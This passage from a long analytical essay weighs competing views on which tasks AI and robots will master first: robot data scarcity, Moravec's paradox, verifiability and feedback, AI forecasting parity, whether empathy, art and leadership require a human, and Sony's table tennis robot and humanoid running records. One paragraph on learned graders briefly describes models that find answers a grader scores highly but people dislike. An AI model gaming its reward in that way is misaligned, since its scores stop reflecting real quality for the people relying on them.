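| Beijing training centre | nearly 30,000 | 3 | Robots doing tasks | Zhang |
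| FTP-1 | 3,000 | 0.3 | Touch | 虎嗅网 |

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is now less than 900 times the size of the biggest collection, down from 100,000 times in 2025. But Goldberg was counting video paired with a robot's motor commands, and most of the growth has come from recordings of people. Touch data, which Brooks considers essential, is still scarce.

Combining the methods could close the rest of the gap quickly. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a target of 2 trillion useful tokens, about what the language model Llama 2 trained on. A robot that produced ten useful tokens a second would need over 6,000 years. The article raises this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and repetition, then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, which leaves 0.7 years. But ten years of simulation and ten of video for each year of robot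 data make 21 years in total, so the last two steps should divide by 21 instead of 100, which gives a little over three years. That is still far less than 100,000 years, although it assumes that the three kinds of data are equally useful and that the robots keep meeting new situations.

Robots still need either more data or something that more of the same data won't provide, though some companies already consider the problem solved. When it had 270,000 hours of data, Generalist AI declared in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robotics was "No Longer Limited By Data". With nearly twice as much, it wrote that GEN-1 "does not solve all tasks".

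### What should stay hard

If this view is right, machines should master running and flying fairly early, because engineers can simulate them. Factory work with identical parts should come next. The last tasks should be those that involve soft or slippery objects, small forces and contact hidden from view, in unfamiliar places. Goldberg mentions changing a light bulb and the work of plumbers and electricians, and The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025) adds tying shoelaces. Brooks's examples include nursing and finding something in a bag by feel. Machines might still need people for such work even after they can prove theorems and win elections for their clients.

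Citing individual tasks to support this view is risky, however, because robots may soon learn to do them. Brooks cited a list of household challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson to show how far robots had to go. Three months later, Physical Intelligence had robots using a key, making a peanut butter sandwich and washing a greasy pan. Most of the tasks required less than nine hours of new data each, though the robots succeeded only about half the time on average. A version of the system without earlier training on robot data completed none of the tasks. The company concluded that scarce data explains Moravec's paradox. Its robot still could not peel an orange without a tool or hang up an inside-out shirt, whose sleeve was too narrow for the gripper.

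Goldberg accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually be common, and if he is right, robots should keep getting better at all these tasks over the next few years as more recordings are collected. If Brooks is right, robots trained only on video should improve at folding and wiping but stall at jobs like finding keys at the bottom of a bag, no matter how many million hours they learn from.

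## The view that feedback and data decide the order

Some researchers predict how soon machines will master a task by looking at how machines can learn it. They think that the task's difficulty for people and its evolutionary age are not much of a guide, so they don't start, as Brooks and Goldberg do, by trying to explain why dexterity is hard for machines and easy for people. A machine that can attempt a task millions of times, and find out each time how well it did, will probably become better at it than any person. Otherwise it has to learn from examples that people have left behind, and it will struggle to do much better than those examples.

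### The tasks that nobody counts

Arvind Narayanan made the case against Moravec's paradox in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay on his site AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would require a sample of all tasks, with a rating of how hard each one is for people and for AI. Narayanan sorts tasks into four groups:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
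|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers mostly ignore two of these groups. Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and AI without attracting attention. Serious researchers tend to avoid tasks that are hard for both because progress on them is so slow. Soccer gets attention because human players show that it can be done, and web search gets attention because it makes people much more productive.

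Suppose 100 tasks were split evenly into four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Half of the tasks that are hard for people would also be hard for AI, as would half of the tasks that are easy for people, so human difficulty would predict nothing about AI difficulty. But anyone who overlooked the 50 uninteresting tasks in the first two groups would find that everything hard for people was easy for AI, and the reverse. The choice of tasks alone would make the paradox look like a law of nature.

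Narayanan hasn't counted the tasks in each group either, so he has shown only that the evidence for the paradox is weak. A roboticist could also reply that Moravec's point doesn't depend on a claim about all tasks, because it is surprising enough that machines struggled for decades with things any toddler can do.

The post *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* offers an explanation for that surprise. The range from what people call easy to what they call very difficult may cover only a small part of the full range of difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 10, people might find level 8 of object recognition easy and level 9 difficult, but find level 0.5 of symbol manipulation easy and level 1.5 very difficult. A machine at level 5 in both would then seem brilliant at algebra and very bad at recognizing objects. This is close to Moravec's position, since it accepts that people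 are far better at seeing than at algebra, but it also means that the pattern could disappear as machines improve.

People used to cite computer vision as proof of Moravec's paradox, but they stopped after 2012 or 2013, when deep learning suddenly made programs much better at recognising objects. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out, but were not yet using graphics chips to run them. He therefore warns against assuming that robotics will improve slowly, because a similar breakthrough could come at any time.

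### Closed and open domains

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec was thinking of programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks. These programs worked only in closed domains, such as chess and the microworlds of early AI, which are narrow and have a complete set of rules. Nobody can list all the rules in advance for open domains such as law, medicine and scientific research. Narayanan thinks many researchers who expect AI to outdo scientists, chief executives and governments are generalising from chess.

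Narayanan suggests two things that might hold AI back in open domains. One is a lack of verifiers, or ways to check an answer. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won each one, but an AI has no quick and accurate way to tell which of a million legal arguments are good. The other is a lack of knowledge about the world. An AI cannot quickly become superhuman at medicine if nobody has discovered the facts it needs. Human lawyers and doctors face the same limits, which is partly why he calls superhuman reasoning a myth.

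But one reasoner can be closer than another to the same limit. No doctor has read all the medical literature, and a machine that had might notice much that doctors miss before it ran out of known facts.

### Four conditions for fast progress

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible and easy to check. A task suits this training best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely track solution quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven smaller ones of equal size is such a task. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out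 whether it is good for people would take years.

Once physical and social skills are included, four conditions matter most:

- **Automatic scoring.** A rule or program can tell whether an attempt succeeded. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the examples of code, which a computer can run, and proofs, which the proof-checking program Lean can verify.
- **Cheap trials.** Attempts are quick, and failures do little harm. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, she summarises his point that self-driving cars have to meet real failures to learn from them. This takes time, and people may not want to be the guinea pigs.
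- **A faithful simulator.** What works in the simulation also works in the world. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that an accurate simulation itself requires a lot of real-world data.
- **A fixed setting.** The rules, objects and surroundings stay the same. Julian Togelius and colleagues, whose work NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* describes, point out that most of the famous game-playing systems were finely tuned to a single game.

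The simulator condition explains why robots learned backflips before laundry. A robot doing a backflip is made of rigid parts whose lengths and weights its makers know. It touches only the ground, and while it is in the air, gravity and its own spin largely determine where it goes. Engineers are unsure of only a few numbers, such as the friction of the floor, and they can vary these between simulated attempts until the policy works for any likely value.

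Handling a T-shirt is hard to simulate. A hand touches the shirt in many places, which all shift as the fabric bends, and the cloth slides over itself and hides most of its surface. A simulator has to track thousands of points on the cloth, stiffness and friction vary between shirts, and small errors can grow with each contact. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives an extreme case, in which each bounce off a disk multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. Twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disk.

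Grasping is more forgiving than pinball because a hand can correct itself on the way, but the robot has to learn to make those corrections. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, showed a video of one of its robots skipping along a pavement and said that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything." He said in Gordon's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025) that someone picking up a bottle uses vision to correct the movement continuously.

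### Ranking five tasks

The table below scores tasks on these conditions to predict an order. A task gets 2 points for each condition it meets, 1 for each it partly meets and 0 for each it doesn't. The scores are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could change most of them by a point.

| Task | Automatic scoring | Cheap trials | Faithful simulator | Fixed setting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
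| Playing table tennis | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Persuading someone in a ten-minute chat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Folding a stranger's laundry | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Writing a novel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Running a company for five years | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Table tennis scores highest because a camera can detect whether the ball landed on the table, a rally takes seconds, and every table is the same size. Its score is one point lower than it would otherwise be because spin and human opponents are hard to simulate.

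When an AI tries to persuade someone in a chat, a program can compare how far the person agrees with a claim before and afterwards. But people's answers are noisy, and each trial takes a person's time. Another language model can play the listener, but it may not be persuaded by the same things. Changing someone's behaviour outside the laboratory would score lower on feedback, because it is much harder to follow up.

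Folding a familiar shirt on a familiar table would score better than folding a stranger's laundry, which could include anything from fitted sheets to delicate dresses. A model can draft a novel quickly, but a reader needs hours to judge it, and readers disagree. A company's profit is easy to measure, but after five years it reflects interest rates and luck as well as management, and nobody can rerun those years. An essay on the Windows on Theory blog similarly separates jobs with short-term goals, such as software development or architecture, from long-term strategy.

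When feedback doesn't favor either laundry or novels, the amount of training data can decide which AI learns first. Developers have a huge number of novels to train on but few recordings of robots folding clothes in strangers' homes, so AI should write a competent novel before it can do the laundry. It might still learn to do the laundry before it writes a novel better than the best human ones, because imitating existing novels helps only to a limited extent in surpassing them.

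This order differs from those of the other views. Moravec's evolutionary argument would put both physical tasks late, but this order puts one of them first. Someone who expects general intelligence to bring every other skill would not expect running a company to lag far behind the other tasks once a machine could do research and engineering. Narayanan might not endorse any ranking, because he thinks AI researchers have a poor record of predicting capabilities. He would rather people prepare for technologies they already know are coming.

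### When no rule can keep score

An earlier forecast based on similar reasoning failed. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers would do relatively well at tasks whose criteria for success "are quantifiable and can readily be evaluated". They assumed that a programmer had to write rules for every situation a computer might face. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes this as a prediction that deep learning proved wrong, since language models now do many tasks for which nobody wrote the rules. The models learned from examples instead, which is why the current version of the view includes data as well as feedback.

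Developers have also found ways to score work that no simple rule can judge. They ask people to choose between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict the choices, and use its predictions as the score. This learned grader can rate millions of answers without further human help. *Rethinking verifiability* also discusses using language models as judges and checking parts of a problem separately. A grader that could recognise a neatly folded shirt would raise the laundry's rating for automatic scoring from 1 to 2, putting it ahead of the novel. So the order depends partly on what developers choose to build graders for.

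A well-known weakness of learned graders is that they reward what raters liked, which is not always what was good. A model trained against one for long enough tends to find answers that score well with the grader but that people don't like. This matters less for folding shirts than for writing novels, because people mostly agree on what a folded shirt looks like. A reader's comment on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* predicts that AI will automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than other hard-to-verify ones. On that reasoning, AI should automate testing a new diet sooner than writing a great novel, since a trial can settle whether the diet works if somebody pays for it.

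Mathematics is the best test so far of how much checking matters. AI systems first did well on competition problems, where developers already had the answers. By 2026 they were solving problems that nobody had solved, and an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. This fits Wei's rule well, because a proof can be checked even when nobody knew the answer beforehand. It fits less well with Narayanan's use of scientific research as an example of an open domain where AI could not yet replace human expertise. Mathematical research is open because nobody knows which idea will work, but the rules for a valid proof are fixed. Software such as Lean can check proofs against those rules, while most of biology has no similar tool. Whether an answer can be checked therefore seems to be a better guide to the order of AI progress than whether the domain is open.

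### How much room there is at the top

Even perfect feedback does not help when a task has a low ceiling, as Legg and Hutter's coin game does. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that trained people are already close to the limit in some important real-world tasks, where most of the remaining error is due to chance. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

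Critics reply that people can mistake their own limits for limits of the task. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to the essay, gives the example of predicting protein shapes, where people got stuck at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

The prediction about forecasting is the easier of the two to test, and AI has caught up with people quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. In the second quarter of 2025, the programs trailed by 20 points a question. The gap was 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual program. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI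 had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time.

The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Good Judgment, the firm that employs the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems were compared with a fixed set of past predictions. Wilson's comparison is stronger on this point because its professionals competed at the same time as the programs.

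Narayanan and Kapoor would expect parity, but an AI that is still improving would also be at parity as it passes the human level. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go well beyond the best people. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, he considers a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film earnings. He replies that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests even, and that professional forecasters have already removed about three times as much uncertainty from mostly geopolitical questions as the markets did from sports.

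Alexander then estimates how good a forecaster could get, using rough analogies with past improvements in forecasting and with computer chess. If good human forecasters gave a 50% chance to something that was going to happen, the best possible AI would on average give it between 54% and 62%. That lead would be valuable to anyone making large bets or policies, but it is much smaller than the lead computers have in chess. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, adds that nobody yet knows how well AI does on less common questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

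Limits on prediction also constrain a forecaster more than someone who can act. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that expert pinball players keep the ball where the flippers can reach it rather than calculating twelve bounces ahead. Similarly, a chief executive who cannot predict next year's demand can sign long contracts or keep cash in reserve, so the limits on forecasting elections may be weak evidence of how well a machine could run a company.

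## The view that some excellence depends on being human

Some philosophers and psychologists think that when someone comforts people, makes art or leads, who they are is part of what counts as doing it well. By contrast, anyone can check a forecast against what happened without knowing who made it.

### Two kinds of dependence

This view often conflates two claims. The first is that people will trust or value something less when it comes from a machine. If so, success depends on a human source only contingently, and that could change as people get used to machines or the machines improve. The second is that coming from a person is part of what makes the thing good. In that case the dependence is constitutive, and a machine could not make up for the lack of a human source by performing better.

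For example, a machine might sign a footballer's name more neatly than she does, but its signature would not be an autograph, because the player has to write that herself. Refusing to let a machine fill in one's tax return is usually different. Someone who refuses because machines make mistakes has no reason to keep refusing once the machines stop making them.

### Care that costs something

The psychologist Anat Perry defended this view of empathy in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). She began by observing that people respond well to a comforting message from an AI until they learn that an AI wrote it. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, quote her two explanations. One is that people who know this can no longer sense that anybody shares their pain or joy. The other is that human empathy takes effort and is limited, while an AI puts no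 time or emotion into its response.

Perry and her co-authors develop the point about effort in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024). People find empathy tiring and often avoid it. A friend who spends an evening listening therefore gives up limited time and energy, which shows that the other person matters to her. A chatbot gives up essentially nothing by replying, and it would have replied just as warmly to anyone else.

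This makes the dependence constitutive only if the sacrifice matters in itself. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) proposes that people value empathy partly as a sign of how someone will treat them in future. A friend who gives up an evening now will probably help next month too. If that were the whole reason, a machine that had proved reliable for years could offer the same assurance without giving anything up. But the friend's sacrifice may also matter in itself, as a gift does, and then a machine's reliability could not replace it. Perry seems undecided. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), a report of one of her talks, lists felt pain, limited capacity and reciprocity as possible reasons why human empathy is valuable.

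Tagesson and Stenseke doubt that scarcity matters. They cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and more willing to hug someone from another social group. The people they hugged would hardly have thought the hug less genuine if they had known the huggers believed this. But the example doesn't quite answer Perry, because the huggers still had limited time and energy, whatever they believed about empathy.

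Tagesson and Stenseke also imagine an AI tuned to treat one person as more important than anyone else. This would address the complaint that chatbots are equally warm to everybody, but not the complaint that their attention involves no sacrifice. A company could ration the program's attention, but the program itself would presumably give nothing up.

### Feeling as well as recognition

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather's *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) makes the stronger claim that empathic AI in medicine is "impossible, immoral, or both". They accept that AI may become very good at cognitive empathy, but note that psychopaths are also very good at it. In clinical empathy, as they define it, a doctor's own emotional responses guide her in imagining what a moment such as a cancer diagnosis is like for a particular patient.

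Drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, they deny that people do this by inference. In their view, a patient's mood affects his doctor directly. She doesn't notice his bowed head, recall that her own head hangs when she is sad, and conclude that he must be sad too. They argue that an AI can only infer, by applying general rules to data about the patient, and that it has no intention of helping him. They require only that doctor and patient both be "emotional beings", not that the doctor have any special inner sensation.

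They also cite evidence that empathy improves treatment. A patient who anxiously mentions that a headache "just kept coming back" may say no more until he senses that the doctor understands why it matters. Patients who believe their doctor is genuinely worried are more likely to trust her, and trust strongly predicts whether they follow her advice. About half of all medical recommendations go unfollowed, so the effect could be large.

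But these studies are about whether patients felt that a doctor cared. A doctor who was a superb actor would presumably get the same results, and a machine might too. Montemayor and colleagues reply that deceiving patients to get these results would be wrong, and that patients who knew the truth would probably benefit less, though they say this prediction needs testing. The medical evidence therefore supports only a contingent dependence on human doctors, and the constitutive claim has to rest on what empathy is.

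People also disagree about what empathy requires. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a plan for a research review, notes that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. An AI could plausibly do both. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that different uses require different abilities, instead of seeking one true definition. A program that books appointments may only need to detect that a caller is upset, while someone dying in a hospice may want a companion who cares that they are dying.

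Human carers do not always feel much either. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that feeding and washing patients is a nurse's job, whether or not she comes to care about them personally. And if feeling is what matters, the carer does not strictly have to be human, since a machine with emotions would seem to qualify. Montemayor and colleagues say that even a conscious machine would lack the right kind of motivation, but they don't show why this must be so.

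### Art as achievement and testimony

*Artistic Crimes* (1979), by the philosopher Denis Dutton, describes a man called Smith who is enthralled by a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. He loses his enthusiasm when a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape, even though the recording sounds the same.

Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed. He argues that every work of art is a kind of performance, and that appreciating it includes understanding what somebody achieved and under what limits. Part of the achievement in playing Liszt is doing it with ten fingers. Forgeries mislead people in the same way. When Han van Meegeren passed off his own paintings as Vermeers, one leading authority called the first of them Vermeer's masterpiece. It may have been a good painting, but it imitated in the twentieth century what Vermeer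 had invented in the seventeenth. Dutton insists that a concern with origins is part of the concept of art, not an accident of taste or culture.

This is a constitutive claim, and it implies that the more easily a superintelligence could write a great symphony, the less we should admire it for doing so, even if the music were better than Beethoven's. Dutton quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Kendall Walton that if God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, since it was too easy to be impressive.

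Dutton leaves room for new kinds of achievement. If speeding up recordings became normal, he writes, listeners might come to admire the engineers, whose achievement would differ from a pianist's but not necessarily be inferior. People might also admire whoever built or directed a composing machine. The philosopher Anthony Cross applies Dutton's idea to a picture that Jason Allen made with the image generator Midjourney and entered in an art competition. The judges didn't know how he had made it. If the offence was misrepresenting an achievement, Allen could have avoided it by labelling the picture honestly, though the picture still wouldn't have been an achievement in painting.

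In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that art is an act of communication, which a program with nothing to communicate cannot perform. He discusses an advertisement in which a father uses Google's Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an Olympic athlete. Nobody expects a child's fan letter to be eloquent. It matters to the athlete because the child means it, and a machine's letter would lack that sincerity even if it were better written. Similarly, the words "I'm sorry" are unoriginal, but a sincere apology is still worth having.

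This argument is very convincing for apologies and fan letters but less so for thrillers, whose readers may not care whether anybody meant the words. Chiang also argues that art requires a huge number of choices, perhaps ten thousand for a ten-thousand-word story, while a prompt contains only a hundred or so. *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* (2024) objects that he ignores the many ways an artist might use such a program. Chiang accepts that someone who refined an image through tens of thousands of words of instructions could deserve to be called an artist, but he doubts that companies want to sell a tool that takes so much work.

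In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), trained readers did no better than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. The paper concludes that knowing the author may change what a poem means to a reader but isn't necessary for enjoying it. The result counts against the view that machine poetry must read badly, but it doesn't refute Dutton, whose argument began with forgeries that had fooled experts.

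### Authority and answerability

Superior judgement doesn't give anyone the right to decide for other people, because authority depends partly on their consent. A traffic engineer who knows better than an elected mayor which road to close can still only advise her. Authority is also stronger when leaders share the risks of their decisions, as a ship's captain does, and when others can hold them to account by dismissing, suing or punishing them.

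Consent is the easiest of these for a machine to obtain, since people could vote to let one govern them. Whether they would, or whether workers would accept one as a manager, is an empirical question. Shared risk doesn't seem essential, since people follow generals, who often command from well behind the front, and chief executives, who may leave a failing company with a large payment.

Accountability is harder for a machine to provide. In *Why care resists coding*, Wagner (2026) argues that care requires somebody who can be held responsible for how they interpret a patient's needs. Wagner's example is a discharged patient who gets automated messages asking about pain and fever. The system may catch warning signs, but it follows a script, and no professional is there to notice what the patient leaves out and answer for the response. The same argument applies at least as strongly to a leader,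 who may send people to war or close the factory where they work. Switching off a machine after a bad decision would prevent further mistakes, but it would be a punishment only if the machine had something to lose.

People can hold a company to account even though it has no feelings, because its owners and managers mind losing money when it is fined. A company could answer for a machine leader in the same way, but the people the machine led might then reasonably conclude that the company's managers were really in charge. This argument about accountability is probably the best case for a constitutive limit on machine leadership. But it only excludes machines that have nothing at stake, so it might not exclude an artificial being with interests of its own.

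### Whether people will change their minds

The contingent claim is a prediction about future attitudes. British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that people currently rate the same comforting reply more highly when they think a human wrote it. Some people hold this preference strongly, but it has limits. Nautilus' *Your Chatbot "Friend" Is Only Pretending to Like You* (2025) describes an experiment by Perry's group in which 40 percent of people were willing to wait up to two years for a human response to an emotional experience, while the other 60 percent preferred an immediate response from a chatbot.

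*In praise of empathic AI* (2024), by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, examines whether AI empathy helps people rather than whether it is real. They note that people become more open to advice from AI after good experiences with it, and that some users of the chatbot Replika regard it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. Inzlicht has since compared today's worries about AI with early fears that the telephone would destroy intimacy. The comparison is only partly fair, because people used the telephone to talk to other people.

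Greater acceptance would settle the contingent claim but not the constitutive one. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank. The John Templeton Foundation's account says this could include a convincing illusion of conversation. Many people would refuse to plug in, apparently because they want real friends as well as the feeling of having them. Even if everyone came to like the machine, the friends they experienced in it would not be real.

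### What it means to exceed people here

Even if the argument that some excellence depends on being human is sound, it may show only that people want something besides skill. Computers have played chess better than the world champion for decades. People still watch human tournaments, but nobody takes this as evidence that humans are better at chess. Similarly, a machine could be better at comforting people than any human, and mourners might still prefer to have a human with them at a funeral.

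The word "exceed" therefore needs care. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) says that an AI companion's empathic performance can exceed ordinary human performance in consistency, availability and lack of judgement. This is a reasonable claim about performance, and experimenters can test it. They can also test how much better people feel afterwards, preferably with participants who know they are talking to a machine, as most users will. But neither test would show that someone had given up their own time for the participants.

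Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns cognitive performance, so a machine could meet it without being anyone's friend. But leadership includes getting people to follow, so a machine that people refuse to follow is a worse leader for as long as they refuse, however good its decisions are. Similarly, a machine has more trouble persuading a listener who distrusts machines.

The view hardly applies to movement and handling objects, since a crate arrives in the same place whether a person or a robot carries it. Sport is an exception, because a motorcycle can outrun every sprinter but its speed is not an athletic achievement. Nursing is also an exception. Wagner cites research in which people found a human's touch more comforting than a robot's, even when the touches were physically identical.

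## Whether machines already out-move people: running, flying, driving and table tennis

Machines have recently beaten people in several physical contests, including sprints on two legs, drone races and table tennis matches. Whether they move better than people depends on whom they beat, how often and under what conditions, and on how much of their success came from strong motors and fast cameras rather than control of their movements.

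### A table tennis robot among professionals

Researchers have built table tennis robots since 1983, but until recently none could challenge a good player. Much of the difficulty comes from spin, which bends the ball's flight and changes its bounce. In serious play the ball can travel at more than 20 metres a second and spin more than 160 times a second, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*, which describes a robot called Ace.

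Nine cameras around Ace's court photograph the ball 200 times a second, and software combines their views to locate it in three dimensions. To measure spin, three more cameras follow the ball through moving mirrors and telephoto lenses. Each pixel in these cameras registers only changes in brightness, which lets them capture motion that would blur in an ordinary picture. As a marking on the ball turns, it changes the brightness of the pixels it crosses, and the software can use this pattern to calculate the rotation up to 700 times a second.

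The racket sits on a custom-built arm with two sliding joints and six turning ones. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Reuters (Dunham, 2026) that competitive shots need at least eight joints: three to position the racket, two to angle it and three for the speed and strength of the shot. A policy updates the arm's movement 1,000 times a second, so it can change a swing that has already begun.

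Engineers trained this policy entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) describes a second program, called a critic, that guided changes to the policy by estimating how well play was going. The critic received perfect information about the simulated ball, while the policy received only imperfect readings like those from the real cameras. The policy learned to combine these readings and anticipate where the ball would go. The policy then worked on the real arm without further training.

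Only strong opponents exposed some of the flaws in Ace's simulator. When people began hitting harder smashes, the team discovered that the simulator overestimated air resistance at high speed and predicted that the ball would drop too soon. Each set of matches gave the engineers better data for the next round of training. Ace learned to hit the ball without demonstrations, but its training still relied on good players for examples of the shots it would face.

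In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost to both professionals it faced, though it took a game from one. The elite players had each played for over ten years and trained an average of 20 hours a week, according to *Nature*'s press summary. Ace hit 16 serves that the elite players failed to return, while they hit eight between them that Ace failed to return. Sony AI (2026) also reports that Ace returned more than 75% of balls at spins of up to 450 radians (about 72 revolutions) a second, which is less than half the spin a ball can reach in top-level play.

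By early 2026, Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports nine sessions between February and April against eight players, all with a current or past world ranking. Ace beat seven of them at least once.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 100% | No |
| Shiomi (woman) | 32 | 75%, then 100% | No |
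| Ono (man) | 296 | 0% | No |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 100% | No |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 100% | Yes |

Sony AI writes that licensed umpires officiated all the matches, but adds in a note that five of the nine sessions were internal assessments without outside umpires. Excluding those five would remove Ace's complete failure against Ono as well as several of its wins, so the lack of outside umpires doesn't clearly make its record look better.

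Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist who ranked 31st in the world when she lost to Ace, thought it could reach the top ten among women and about 50th among men. Her estimate for women is plausible, since Ace lost only one match against the four women. Her estimate for men looks generous, because Ace lost to a man who had never ranked above 296th and won only one match in three against another whose best ranking was 99th. Hirano expected men with better serves or more power to break through its defence. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals do, but it cannot produce their most extreme spin.

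The format may also have helped Ace. Matches were the best of three games, and every opponent was new to it. Dürr told Dunham that professionals are very good at finding an opponent's weaknesses. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has won and lost against Ace, noticed that it answered complex spin with complex spin but gave a simple return to a simple serve, which set up an easy attack. However, Shiomi won a match against Ace in February but none when she came back three weeks later. Ace plays at a professional level but is not yet superhuman at table tennis, since the best men would probably beat it.

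### The time budget of one fast shot

A table tennis table is 2.74 metres long. If a ball crosses it at 20 metres a second, the arithmetic is simple:

- Flight time from end to end is 2.74 ÷ 20, or about 137 milliseconds.
- An elite player takes roughly 230 milliseconds to react, in which time the ball would travel 4.6 metres.
- Ace takes 20.2 milliseconds, in which time the ball travels 40 centimetres. That leaves about 117 milliseconds to move the arm.

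Air resistance slows a real ball, and players gain time by standing back from the table, but a person still has little chance of returning a smash if they wait to see it before responding. Good players start early, judging from the opponent's body and the course of the match. Hirano described predicting where an opponent expects the next serve, or attacking more when she senses that the opponent is discouraged. She could do none of this against Ace. It could not get discouraged, and it moved early, stopped and then hit, which made the direction of its shots hard to guess.

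People have to predict a shot before it happens, whereas Ace can largely wait and measure it. Ace's control is very good, but the extra 200 milliseconds make its job easier. If anything, the human players seem more remarkable, since they can win points against a machine that reacts eleven times faster.

### Running records and the wall at the end

Two-legged robots improved even faster. In April 2025 the winner of a half-marathon for robots in Beijing took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, and most of the robots did not finish. A year later a robot called Lightning, made by the phone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that Lightning hit a barricade near the end and fell, and people helped it up. Officials disqualified the marathon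 runner Dorando Pietri at the 1908 Olympics for accepting similar help.

Robots beat human sprint records in August 2026 at the World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing. A robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the opening day, faster than Usain Bolt's 9.58. The same model ran 8.86 three days later and 8.64 in the final. The best time at the previous year's Games was 21.50 seconds, according to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), which also gives the other Games results below.

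| Event | Best robot time | Men's world record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 10% less time |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 11% less time |
| 1,500 metres | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 | 31% less time |
| Half-marathon (autonomous robots only) | 50:26 | 57:20 | 12% less time |
| 4 × 100 metres relay | 4:11.44 | 36.84 s | Nearly seven times slower |

The lead at 1,500 metres is large because people have to pace themselves over that distance, while a robot mainly has to keep its motors cool and its battery charged. In the relay, where robots had to pass a baton to a teammate, their performance went from superhuman to very poor. Four runs at Tiangong Ultra's best speed would together take about 35 seconds, but the only team to finish the race took more than four minutes. A team member explained that the track was just 2.1 metres wide, so large robots following preset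 paths at speed could easily collide during the exchange.

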